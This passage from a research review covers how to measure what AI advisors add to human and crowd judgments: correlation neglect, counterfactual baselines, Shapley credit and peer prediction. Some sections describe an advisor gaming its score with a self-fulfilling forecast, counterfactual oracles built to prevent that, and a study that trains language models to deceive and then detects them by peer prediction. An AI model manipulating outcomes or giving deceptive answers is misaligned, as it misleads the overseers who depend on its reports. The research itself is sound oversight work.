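All these definitions assume an ideal user. Amin and colleagues prove that, for the Brier and logarithmic scores,

realized gain = marginal value − cost of misuse

For the Brier score, the loss from misuse is the mean squared difference between the overseer's final probability and the one an ideal user would have reached.

A common form of misuse is *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose an overseer who has the consensus hears from the informed advisor and multiplies the two sets of odds, although the advisor has already used the consensus signal. The overseer's probability becomes 0.974 where 0.903 is correct, and 0.873 where 0.632 is correct. This error adds 0.025 to the overseer's Brier score, more than the 0.017 improvement available from the advisor's information, so the score worsens from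 0.160 to 0.168. The score is worse still, at 0.180, with an advisor that only echoes the consensus, because the overseer takes its 0.8 as independent confirmation and concludes that the probability is 0.941.

The table gives the change in payoff per case, compared with acting on the consensus alone.

| Overseer acts above | Informed advisor, ideal use | Informed advisor, double-counting | Echo, double-counting |
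|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | +0.017 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.9 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.050 |

The harm falls on overseers who need to be very sure before they act. At a threshold of 0.9, an overseer with only the consensus would rightly never act. An overseer who treats the echo as confirmation acts in half of all cases and loses 0.1 each time they act.

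The harm from double-counting depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Amin and colleagues model the human and the AI as each drawing on a common pool of clues, and define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A person who ignores the overlap still gains from any AI if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes that person worse off if it is above one half. For example, suppose the overlap is two-thirds and the human's evidence is as precise as the prior knowledge that everyone shares. The AI then does harm if its evidence is less than about two-thirds as precise as the human's. If its evidence is more than about 11% more precise than the human's, the AI alone does better than the two together. With an overlap above three-quarters, the two together are never the best option.

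People may also give an AI too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ChatBench, a data set of 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. In a simulation, correcting the weight raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

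Trusting an AI more does not always help. In Kong and colleagues' model, making the AI more capable can lower the accuracy of someone who fully trusts it and ignores the overlap, once the overlap passes 50%. For someone who trusts it as little as the ChatBench participants did, this can happen only once the overlap passes 86%. The ChatBench data are not enough to determine how far people ignore overlap, because the overlap in that experiment was small.

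Guo and colleagues also found large gaps between available and obtained value when they reanalyzed two of other researchers' data sets. In one, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available value, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers only about 30%. In the other, 1,088 people answered four kinds of questions with AI advice. The reductions in their squared error were 12% to 37% of the value available from the advice. This range is approximate, because the available value assumes an ideal reading of people's first answers, while the reductions start from the answers as people gave them.

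An advisor with more to add does not necessarily improve people's decisions more. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise, and the other used only the four readable ones. Both AIs had an average error of about 14%, but the six-fact AI had about 75% more to add to people's guesses, measured in squared error. People's average error still fell by similar amounts, 6.24 percentage points with the six-fact AI and 5.96 with the other (p = 0.555).

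A clear difference appeared only when the screen also highlighted the facts behind what the AI's prediction added to human guesses, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points (p < 0.001). Because the researchers had built the extra information into the task, this shows that highlighting can help, but not how much it would help elsewhere.

Even a perfectly rational overseer may be unable to gain the available value from an AI's advice without knowing how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider an overseer who knows how their own judgments relate to the AI's and to the truth, but knows only a lower limit on how closely the AI's judgments track the truth. Giving the AI a small weight is certain to help on average if its errors are unrelated or opposite to the overseer's. If the two tend to make the same errors, the AI must be better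 or the overseer less accurate for this to be guaranteed.

Byun and Wilder found that language models' errors on forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated with people's errors. Telling the models to focus on what others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A good track record would let the overseer estimate how to weight a model's answers against people's, but new models and new uses often don't have one.

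### Crediting an advisor for its questions

An advisor can also help by identifying what to find out next. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested this ability on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, eight AI models received the same news articles and proposed a *crux*, a smaller question that should be settled within a window of up to 30 days and change people's beliefs about the main one. A separate model determined the answer to each crux and when it became known. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average in the 24 hours after it, p′. Each crux earned

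p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

bits, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cruxes that the separate model could not settle earned zero.

The researchers wanted to measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty on average, but history reveals only one answer to each crux. The formula still works because its average score over the possible answers equals the expected reduction in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. In the running example, the consensus is 0.8 and the second signal is the crux. There is a 62% chance that the signal points to yes, in which case the belief rises to 0.903 and the crux scores 0.057 bits. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.632 and the crux scores 0.109 bits. The average score, and therefore the expected reduction in entropy, is 0.077 bits.

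An evaluator could score the change in entropy directly and get the same average, but the two results would be +0.263 and −0.228 bits, so estimating the average would take more cases. The two scoring methods differ only by a multiple of p′ − p, which averages to zero if the price's errors in each direction cancel out. Dai and colleagues checked that their prices met this condition on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.016 bits per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.014 and GPT-5.4 0.013. Picking a moment in the window at random would have earned 0.007. The other five models did not do significantly better than random choice, and the researchers did not correct for testing eight models. Choosing the best moment in hindsight would have earned 0.129, but nobody could have predicted all of those price movements. The researchers did not test newer models because those models' training data might contain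 the answers.

Small differences in a crux's wording changed its score greatly. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one main question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Cruxes about an arrest earned 0.135 bits when police arrested two suspects and the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. A crux that also required charges earned 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the news. Even the arrest would not have affected a decision that depended on whether the probability was above 0.5.

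A belief can also change without becoming more accurate. The score never uses the outcome of the main question, and it can't be negative, so it counts noise as information. If a rumour pushes a price from 0.5 to 0.8 and a denial brings it back to 0.5, the two moves score 0.28 and 0.32 bits, although traders end up with the belief they started with. Unrelated news on the same day can also move the price.

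When Dai and colleagues told other AI forecasters the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less. Many of its high-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements, which can move a market but provide weaker evidence about the outcome.

In the other check, the answer to the crux was yes for 32.4% of the main questions that ended in yes and 29.5% of those that ended in no, a difference that could be chance. This comparison can miss useful cruxes because a yes to some of them makes the main event less likely, and these cancel out the cruxes where a yes makes it more likely. The difference was 11 to 12 percentage points for each of the three best models, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

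## Estimating what people would have believed without the advisor

The comparisons so far have used a consensus formed before people heard the advisor's forecasts. But people adopt useful advice, which changes the consensus. Suppose the independent advisor publishes its forecasts and the group combines them perfectly with what it already knew. The consensus then matches the informed advisor's forecasts, and its Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.143. An evaluator who tests the advisor against this new consensus will measure a contribution of zero, down from 0.017, because the group has already taken its advice.

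Most of the contribution disappears even if the group listens only partly. If the consensus moves halfway, the informed advisor leads it by 0.004, a quarter of the original lead, because the lead depends on the square of the remaining distance.

The evaluator needs the *counterfactual consensus*, which is what the group or overseer would have believed if the advisor had not spoken. Nobody can observe it on a question where the advisor spoke, but the evaluator can estimate it in three ways.

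| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze beliefs before the advice arrives | Without the advice, people would have learned and reconsidered nothing more | A minute or so per question |
| Withhold the advice from random people or on random questions | The two groups are otherwise alike, and the advice does not reach the second group indirectly | Some decisions go without help, and the samples must be large |
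| Recompute the group forecast without one member | The other members' forecasts do not depend on the missing one | Almost nothing, if the individual forecasts are on file |

### Freezing and withholding in the same trial

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used the first two methods on the same task. In the trial, 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, read difficult written cases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. After answering, a randomly chosen 53 saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answer once. The other 44 saw no suggestions.

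| Who answered | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with AI, before the suggestions | 25.4% |
| The same clinicians, after the suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The AI appears to have added 32 percentage points when measured against the frozen answers, but 20 when measured against the other group. The two groups' unaided answers differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the trial doesn't show why. The clinicians with AI had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), and they may also have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial (REFINe)*, describes it as open label, so participants knew which group they were in.

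If low effort is the explanation, the frozen answers understate what these clinicians would have believed without the advisor, and 20 points is the better estimate. An evaluator who relies on frozen beliefs can reduce this problem by scoring both the first and last answers, or by not revealing in advance which questions will come with advice.

The measured effect of an advisor also depends on what other help the comparison group has. In the kidney trial, participants without AI had no outside help, which is unusual in practice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) let its control group use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and assigned some of them to one of three older models. The models alone named a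 relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

### Withholding by question or by person

Withholding advice on random questions is efficient because the same people answer both with and without advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in which a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly selected bail cases. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate.

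This design assumes that a person without advice today behaves like someone who has never had any. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people change as they use it. They split the full effect of an advisor into an immediate effect, the effect the first time someone gets advice, and a habituation effect, how that effect changes with use. They also define a *skilling effect*, the difference between someone who has just lost the advisor and someone who never had it.

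The skilling effect can distort the result in either direction. Suppose an overseer scores 0.160 without the informed advisor and 0.143 with it. After a year of relying on it, the overseer has stopped doing research and scores 0.180 on questions where the evaluator withholds the advice. The measured contribution is 0.037, but 0.020 of that is lost skill. If the overseer had instead learned from the advisor and scored 0.150 without it, the measured contribution would be only 0.007.

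Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the advisor throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. They also recommend running the advisor on cases where people don't see its advice and recording its forecasts. The evaluator can then score those forecasts against beliefs they did not influence.

Withholding by person avoids some of these problems but needs many people. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran such a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Because a clinician could not realistically switch back and forth between patients, they assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a language model and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, but the two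 groups saw patients in different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

There were only 196 failures in all, so that result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. But the advice did affect the clinicians' judgments. In a review of 2,000 consultations, experts were more likely to call the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had AI help (odds ratio 1.74).

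Advice can also reach the people who are supposed to go without it. The Kenyan researchers had to exclude 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. On a forecasting site or in a market, everyone sees the same public number, so hiding the advice from half the participants would still leave the consensus influenced by it. The evaluator would have to withhold the advice from everyone on some questions, or set up separate groups that can't see each other's forecasts.

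### Leaving one member out

If the consensus is a formula applied to individual forecasts, the evaluator can remove one member's forecast and recalculate the consensus. The resulting loss of accuracy is that member's *leave-one-out contribution*. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, measured each judge's contribution relative to the group and gave weight only to judges whose contribution was positive. In the published version, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, they tested this method on 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events. It worked better than a plain average and better than weighting judges by their own accuracy.

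Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, applied the same idea to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. For Massachusetts in the week ending December 25, 2021, the least accurate of nine models contributed the most. Its error score was 123.4, compared with 20.4 for one of the better models, but it was the only model that forecast too many deaths, so including it offset the others' shared error. A single week's result may be luck, and over 109 weeks and 50 states, the more accurate models generally contributed more, although the rankings by contribution and accuracy differed slightly.

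A leave-one-out contribution also depends on how the group combines its forecasts. If the group in the running example averages the consensus forecast with the independent advisor's, its score improves from 0.160 to 0.1597. The advisor's contribution is then only 0.0003, even though its signal could have improved the score by 0.017.

The more serious limitation is that if the other members read a forecast before giving their own, the consensus recalculated without it still reflects its influence. With a group of AI forecasters, the evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the whole discussion without one of them. This may be worth the extra computation, because such discussions change forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not. People would still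 remember the forecast in a second discussion, so for them the evaluator needs forecasts recorded before the first.

### Two advisors with the same signal

Suppose two advisors both have the same 70% signal, and the group knows this and uses the signal only once. Each advisor's leave-one-out contribution is zero, because the other still supplies the signal, but the group would lose 0.017 if both were removed.

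The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the total as if the advisors arrived one at a time. Each advisor's value is the average improvement it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. Here, whichever advisor arrives first adds 0.017 and the second adds nothing, so each gets half, or about 0.0087. Assigning credit by the actual order of arrival would give the whole amount to whoever spoke first. With n advisors, each group of s others gets a weight of s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the share of orders in which exactly those advisors arrive before the one being valued.

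Leave-one-out contributions can also add up to more than the total contribution, as in the earlier example of two coins, where each is useless without the other.

| Case | Improvement from both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advisors with the same signal | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0087 |
| Two advisors who each see one coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Leave-one-out is right for an overseer deciding whether to cancel one of two duplicate subscriptions, because cancelling one loses nothing, but it is wrong if the overseer applies it to both at once and cancels both. The Shapley value suits dividing credit or a fixed budget, because the shares always add up to the total. It doesn't predict the effect of any decision, since no change to this pair would alter the score by 0.0087. It also rewards copying, because either developer could raise its share from a half to two-thirds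 by releasing its advisor under a second name.

In Kim, Ray and Reich's main comparison of ten COVID-19 models, eight had positive Shapley values but only five had positive leave-one-out contributions. An average that already includes the nine other models is harder to improve. The researchers had to modify the Shapley formula slightly because a group with no models has no forecast to score. In the running example, the consensus serves as the forecast for that group. The number of possible groups doubles with each added model, so ten models give about a thousand groups and thirty give about a billion. The R package *modelimportance* (2026) calculates each model's importance within an ensemble.

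### When most of the group consults similar models

Duplicate signals become a problem for the reference view too once many forecasters use AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The errors of two models, measured as forecast minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77. When k equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Averaging three such models is therefore only as good as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of models grows.

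Any two cautious forecasters will have correlated errors even if they share no information, because both will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. In the running example, the consensus and the independent advisor use unrelated signals, yet the correlation between their errors is 0.73. An evaluator can remove this effect by calculating the correlation between forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, both correlations are then zero.

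*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models duplicate one another, because it examines what each model adds to a combined forecast. On questions from the Metaculus AI Benchmark, many leading models made such similar predictions that extra forecasts from the same or similar models had limited value. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions differed more from the others'.

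Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed into human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between the start of November and the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). After controlling for the crowd's simultaneous movement toward the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance toward the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

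This is weak evidence that the crowd was unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It covered the first few months of ChatGPT, before the three models Spiro used existed. People on Metaculus also had little reason to copy an AI, because the crowd forecast better than the best model (Brier scores of 0.084 and 0.161, where lower is better). They have more reason now, because Wilson found no significant gap between the best bots and professional forecasters by the summer of 2026.

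If most of the group now consults models that share the 70% signal, the group may be using that signal correctly. In that case, the consensus scores 0.143, and a new advisor built on a similar model adds nothing to it. The new advisor's own contribution is close to zero because people would otherwise have asked another advisor, but all such advisors together contribute 0.017.

The other possibility is correlation neglect. If the group counts the shared signal twice, its probabilities become 0.956 and 0.424 instead of 0.903 and 0.632, and its score is 0.161, slightly worse than without any AI. If it counts the signal three times, its score worsens to 0.205. An advisor that counted the signal once would beat the group that counted it twice by 0.018 and appear well informed, although it would know nothing that the group did not.

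An evaluator can ask panel members which models they used and keep a separate panel that uses none. Such a panel is expensive, and its members may still read articles that AI helped to write. It is also unclear how much AI advice narrows the range of opinion. In the forecasting trial *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six questions, and those assisted by a leading model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group assisted by a weaker one. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd's predictions less diverse.

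### Advice that changes the outcome

So far, the advice has changed only what people believe, but it can also change what happens. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast cannot affect the event. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%. Otherwise, depositors panic and the chance becomes 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.010, so an advisor minimizing its expected score would forecast 99% and cause the failure.

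Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. A mechanism hides a small random fraction of the answers from everyone, and an automatic system scores these with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. People read the remaining answers, for which the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden, which for the bank means reporting 5%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies because what happens when people read the answer doesn't affect the reward.

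Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned without the prediction, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its public predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people saw the prediction. A public prediction for that company would have come true only if it had been 10.5.

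*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that this answers the wrong question, because once people read the answer, they are no longer in the world it describes. The paper looks instead for answers that stay true after people read them. There are usually several, as with the bank, and choosing one helps decide what happens. Which kind of answer is better depends on its use. An engineer deciding whether to repair a dam needs to know whether it would fail without the warning, while an investor planning around a published profit forecast needs to know what will happen after everyone has read it.

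The oracle's answers are only as good as the scoring on the occasions when they are hidden. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Nobody may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world influenced by the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the answer is hidden only in the model that the AI uses for planning. People then never lose a real answer, but the method depends on that model being accurate.

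The occasions when the advice is hidden also serve as random withholding, because they show both what people believed and what happened without it. But they accumulate slowly. Detecting the informed advisor's lead takes about 250 of them, so if the mechanism hides 5% of the answers, the evaluator needs about 5,000 questions in total. Some of the hidden answers may also be warnings that somebody needed.

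## Giving credit when the answer is never revealed

Every measure so far needs the outcomes of at least some questions. Many questions people ask an advisor have no outcome, or none that arrives in time. A forecast about the climate in 2060 will resolve long after the advisor is out of use. Nobody will see what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. No later event settles whether a scientific paper deserved publication. Sometimes an answer exists, but finding it would cost more than the advice is worth.

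An evaluator can nearly always collect more opinions, but rewarding advisors for agreeing with other judges can encourage them to skip the work of judging. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain how this happens when students grade one another's essays. Students can see an essay's length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they expect their classmates to grade on these, they can do the same and agree with everyone without reading the essay.

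### Scoring a report by how well it predicts another

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005. It credits a report for helping to predict someone else's report. A version that measures this credit in bits has four steps.

1. The advisor and a second judge, the *peer*, answer the same question without seeing each other's reports.
2. The evaluator works out how likely each possible report from the peer is.
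3. The evaluator reads the advisor's report and updates those probabilities.
4. The advisor earns log₂(new probability ÷ old probability) for whatever the peer actually reported.

Suppose the peers in the running example only repeat the consensus. At the second step, the evaluator gives the peer an even chance of reporting 0.8 or 0.2. The echo's report makes the peer's report certain, so the echo earns log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit every time. The independent advisor, whose signal matches the consensus 62% of the time, earns log₂(0.62 ÷ 0.5) = 0.310 bits when they match and loses 0.396 bits when they don't, for an average of 0.042 bits.

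The independent advisor still does best by being honest, since reporting the opposite of its signal would lose it 0.128 bits on average. But the echo scores about 24 times as much as the independent advisor, even though it adds no information of its own.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example where the same thing happens. Graders can judge an essay by its length, its writing or its quality. Two graders always agree about length, which is unrelated to quality, but each grader's impression of quality is right only 70% of the time. Under the scoring above, graders each earn 1 bit for reporting length, 0.32 bits for reporting on the writing, and 0.019 bits for reporting on quality.

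### Taking out what everyone already knows

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking for the low-effort answer as well and paying only for what the other report adds to it. They assume that better-informed people know what less-informed people will say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, and those who know that it is Maine can usually predict that guess.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts from the consensus, an 80% chance that the answer is yes, and the peer has a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. The peer's signal then has a 62% chance of pointing to yes. A yes from the independent advisor raises that chance to 66.1%, and a no lowers it to 55.3%. The echo's report leaves it at 62%, so the echo gets no credit.

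| Advisor | Peer repeats the consensus | Peer reports its own 70% signal | The same peer, starting from the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 1 bit | 0.042 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.0085 |
| Informed | 1 bit | 0.050 | 0.0085 |

Only the last column gives credit for the second signal alone. The credit is small because the peer's signal is a poor stand-in for the event. The second signal provides 0.077 bits about the event itself, nine times as much as it provides about the peer's report. An evaluator would need about 220 known outcomes to detect that contribution on the logarithmic score, or about 2,100 questions with one such peer. If the peer knew only the consensus, every number in the last column would be zero, because peer prediction can't reward an advisor for knowing something that nobody else has any evidence of.

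The calculation also requires the evaluator to know how the reports relate to one another, which is hard for yes-or-no answers and harder for written ones. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to estimate how probable one review of a scientific paper is, given another. A second version also gave the model the paper's abstract, so that a review earned credit only for what it added to the abstract. Both versions scored human reviews above GPT-4's, and GPT-4's above GPT-3.5's. The second version penalized the AI reviews more than the first did, as expected if they mostly restated the paper.

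### Answers more common than people predicted

Another approach asks people to predict the other answers themselves. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a score that rewards answers for being more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and estimates what share of the group will give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* then adds two parts:

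- an information score, the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares
- a prediction score, which is higher the closer the respondent's estimates are to the actual shares

The first part favors honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate how common it is. A respondent who believes this has reason to report a sincere opinion even if it is a minority view.

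*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used the idea to choose an answer. Its *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known.

Suppose that 80% of people vote "yes" and expect 95% of the group to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer is "no", but expect 80% to vote "yes". The average prediction for "no" is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The actual share is 20%, which is higher than predicted, so "no" wins even though most people voted "yes". Under the Bayesian truth serum, the information score is +1.60 bits for "no" and −0.20 for "yes". The people who voted "yes" lose another 0.20 bits for their poor predictions.

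MIT reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The rule relies on the strong assumptions that people answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and predict one another without bias, and that some of them know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake.

The question must also let private information affect the answer. In the running example, each member of a large panel might have the consensus and a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. If the consensus points to yes, everyone votes yes and predicts that everyone else will too, so nothing is surprising and everyone scores zero. The evaluator could instead ask whether the consensus of 0.8 is too low. If the event is going to happen, 70% of the panel will say it is too low, while the average prediction of that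 share will be 63%. If the event isn't going to happen, 30% will say it is too low, while the average prediction will be 59%. A simple majority would also give the right answer here, so most of the improvement comes from asking about the consensus instead of the event.

### Peer prediction with a weak expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. One answer serves as the source and another as the target, and a separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's text with and without seeing the source's text. The source's score is the first log probability minus the second. Every answer serves in both roles. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer or judge which answer is better.

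Two theorems describe when honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. If all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. If their starting beliefs differ but come from a common distribution, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. Neither theorem rules out collusion, and "honest" here means reporting what one believes, which may be wrong.

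In the training experiment, the researchers taught a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it, without using any correct answers, to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. The expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

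The researchers also tested whether the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive models were over 100 times the expert's size, and it generally did better as the size gap grew. According to the researchers, an expert who can't solve a problem alone depends more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, without instructions to deceive.

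The trend has exceptions. When the researchers paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter participant higher on 80% of questions. But a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter participant on only 44% of questions, and the best result in the comparison, 81%, came from an expert larger than the participants.

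Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. The next table shows the correlation between each kind of score and whether an answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

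Qiu and colleagues point out that a correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label is usually low. This explains the small correlations but not the negative ones. With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive slightly lower scores than wrong ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

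In a presentation of the work, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that participants have no incentive to report information they know no one else has, and that participants might collude. They suggest using a larger and more varied group to address both problems, but call this more a heuristic than a robust solution.

### Mistakes that models share

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, were much more pessimistic about judging answers without known outcomes. They asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions from four benchmarks, 25 times each, and combined the answers using five rules, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. No rule consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, every rule did about as well as guessing, though 100 questions are too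 few to reliably distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing.

The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether they were right. When more than one model was wrong on a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared knowledge can't explain why some pairs also tended to agree, with correlations of up to 0.35, when the researchers showed them random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D.

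On 35 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, so a rule that follows models' votes starts at a disadvantage there. On the other benchmarks, choosing the opposite did no better than chance. The 80% result is therefore not evidence that the surprisingly popular answer is usually wrong, but it does show that the method didn't correct the models' shared errors on these questions.

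The surprisingly popular rule also performs poorly when models make unrelated mistakes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Majority Voting* that majority voting then gives the right answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. In their simulation of four models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, majority voting was right on 85% of two-choice questions and the surprisingly popular rule on 80%. A rule that weighted the models by their accuracy reached 91%. The researchers estimated these weights without correct answers, using how often the models agreed. But on real four-choice questions where at least two of four models had picked the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17% of the time and their best method 25%. The surprisingly popular rule therefore helps in a fairly narrow case, where most respondents share a mistake and a minority knows better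 and expects others to make it.

The pessimistic results are compatible with those of Qiu and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. In the training experiment, the model had known many of the right answers before the researchers taught it to deceive, and most of the participants that generated answers were honest, so peer prediction only had to bring out what the models already believed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked whether models' beliefs are true. If every model believes the same falsehood, reporting that falsehood is honest and earns credit, because it helps to predict the other answers.

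Suppose the advisor and the peer in the running example are built on the same model, so they share one 70% signal instead of having separate ones. Starting from the consensus, the advisor now scores 0.958 bits instead of 0.0085, over a hundred times as much, although it knows no more about the event. If the shared signal were a coin toss unrelated to the event, the advisor would score a full bit. The evaluator can reduce this problem by starting from both the consensus and an ordinary model's answers, but only for mistakes that the ordinary model also makes.

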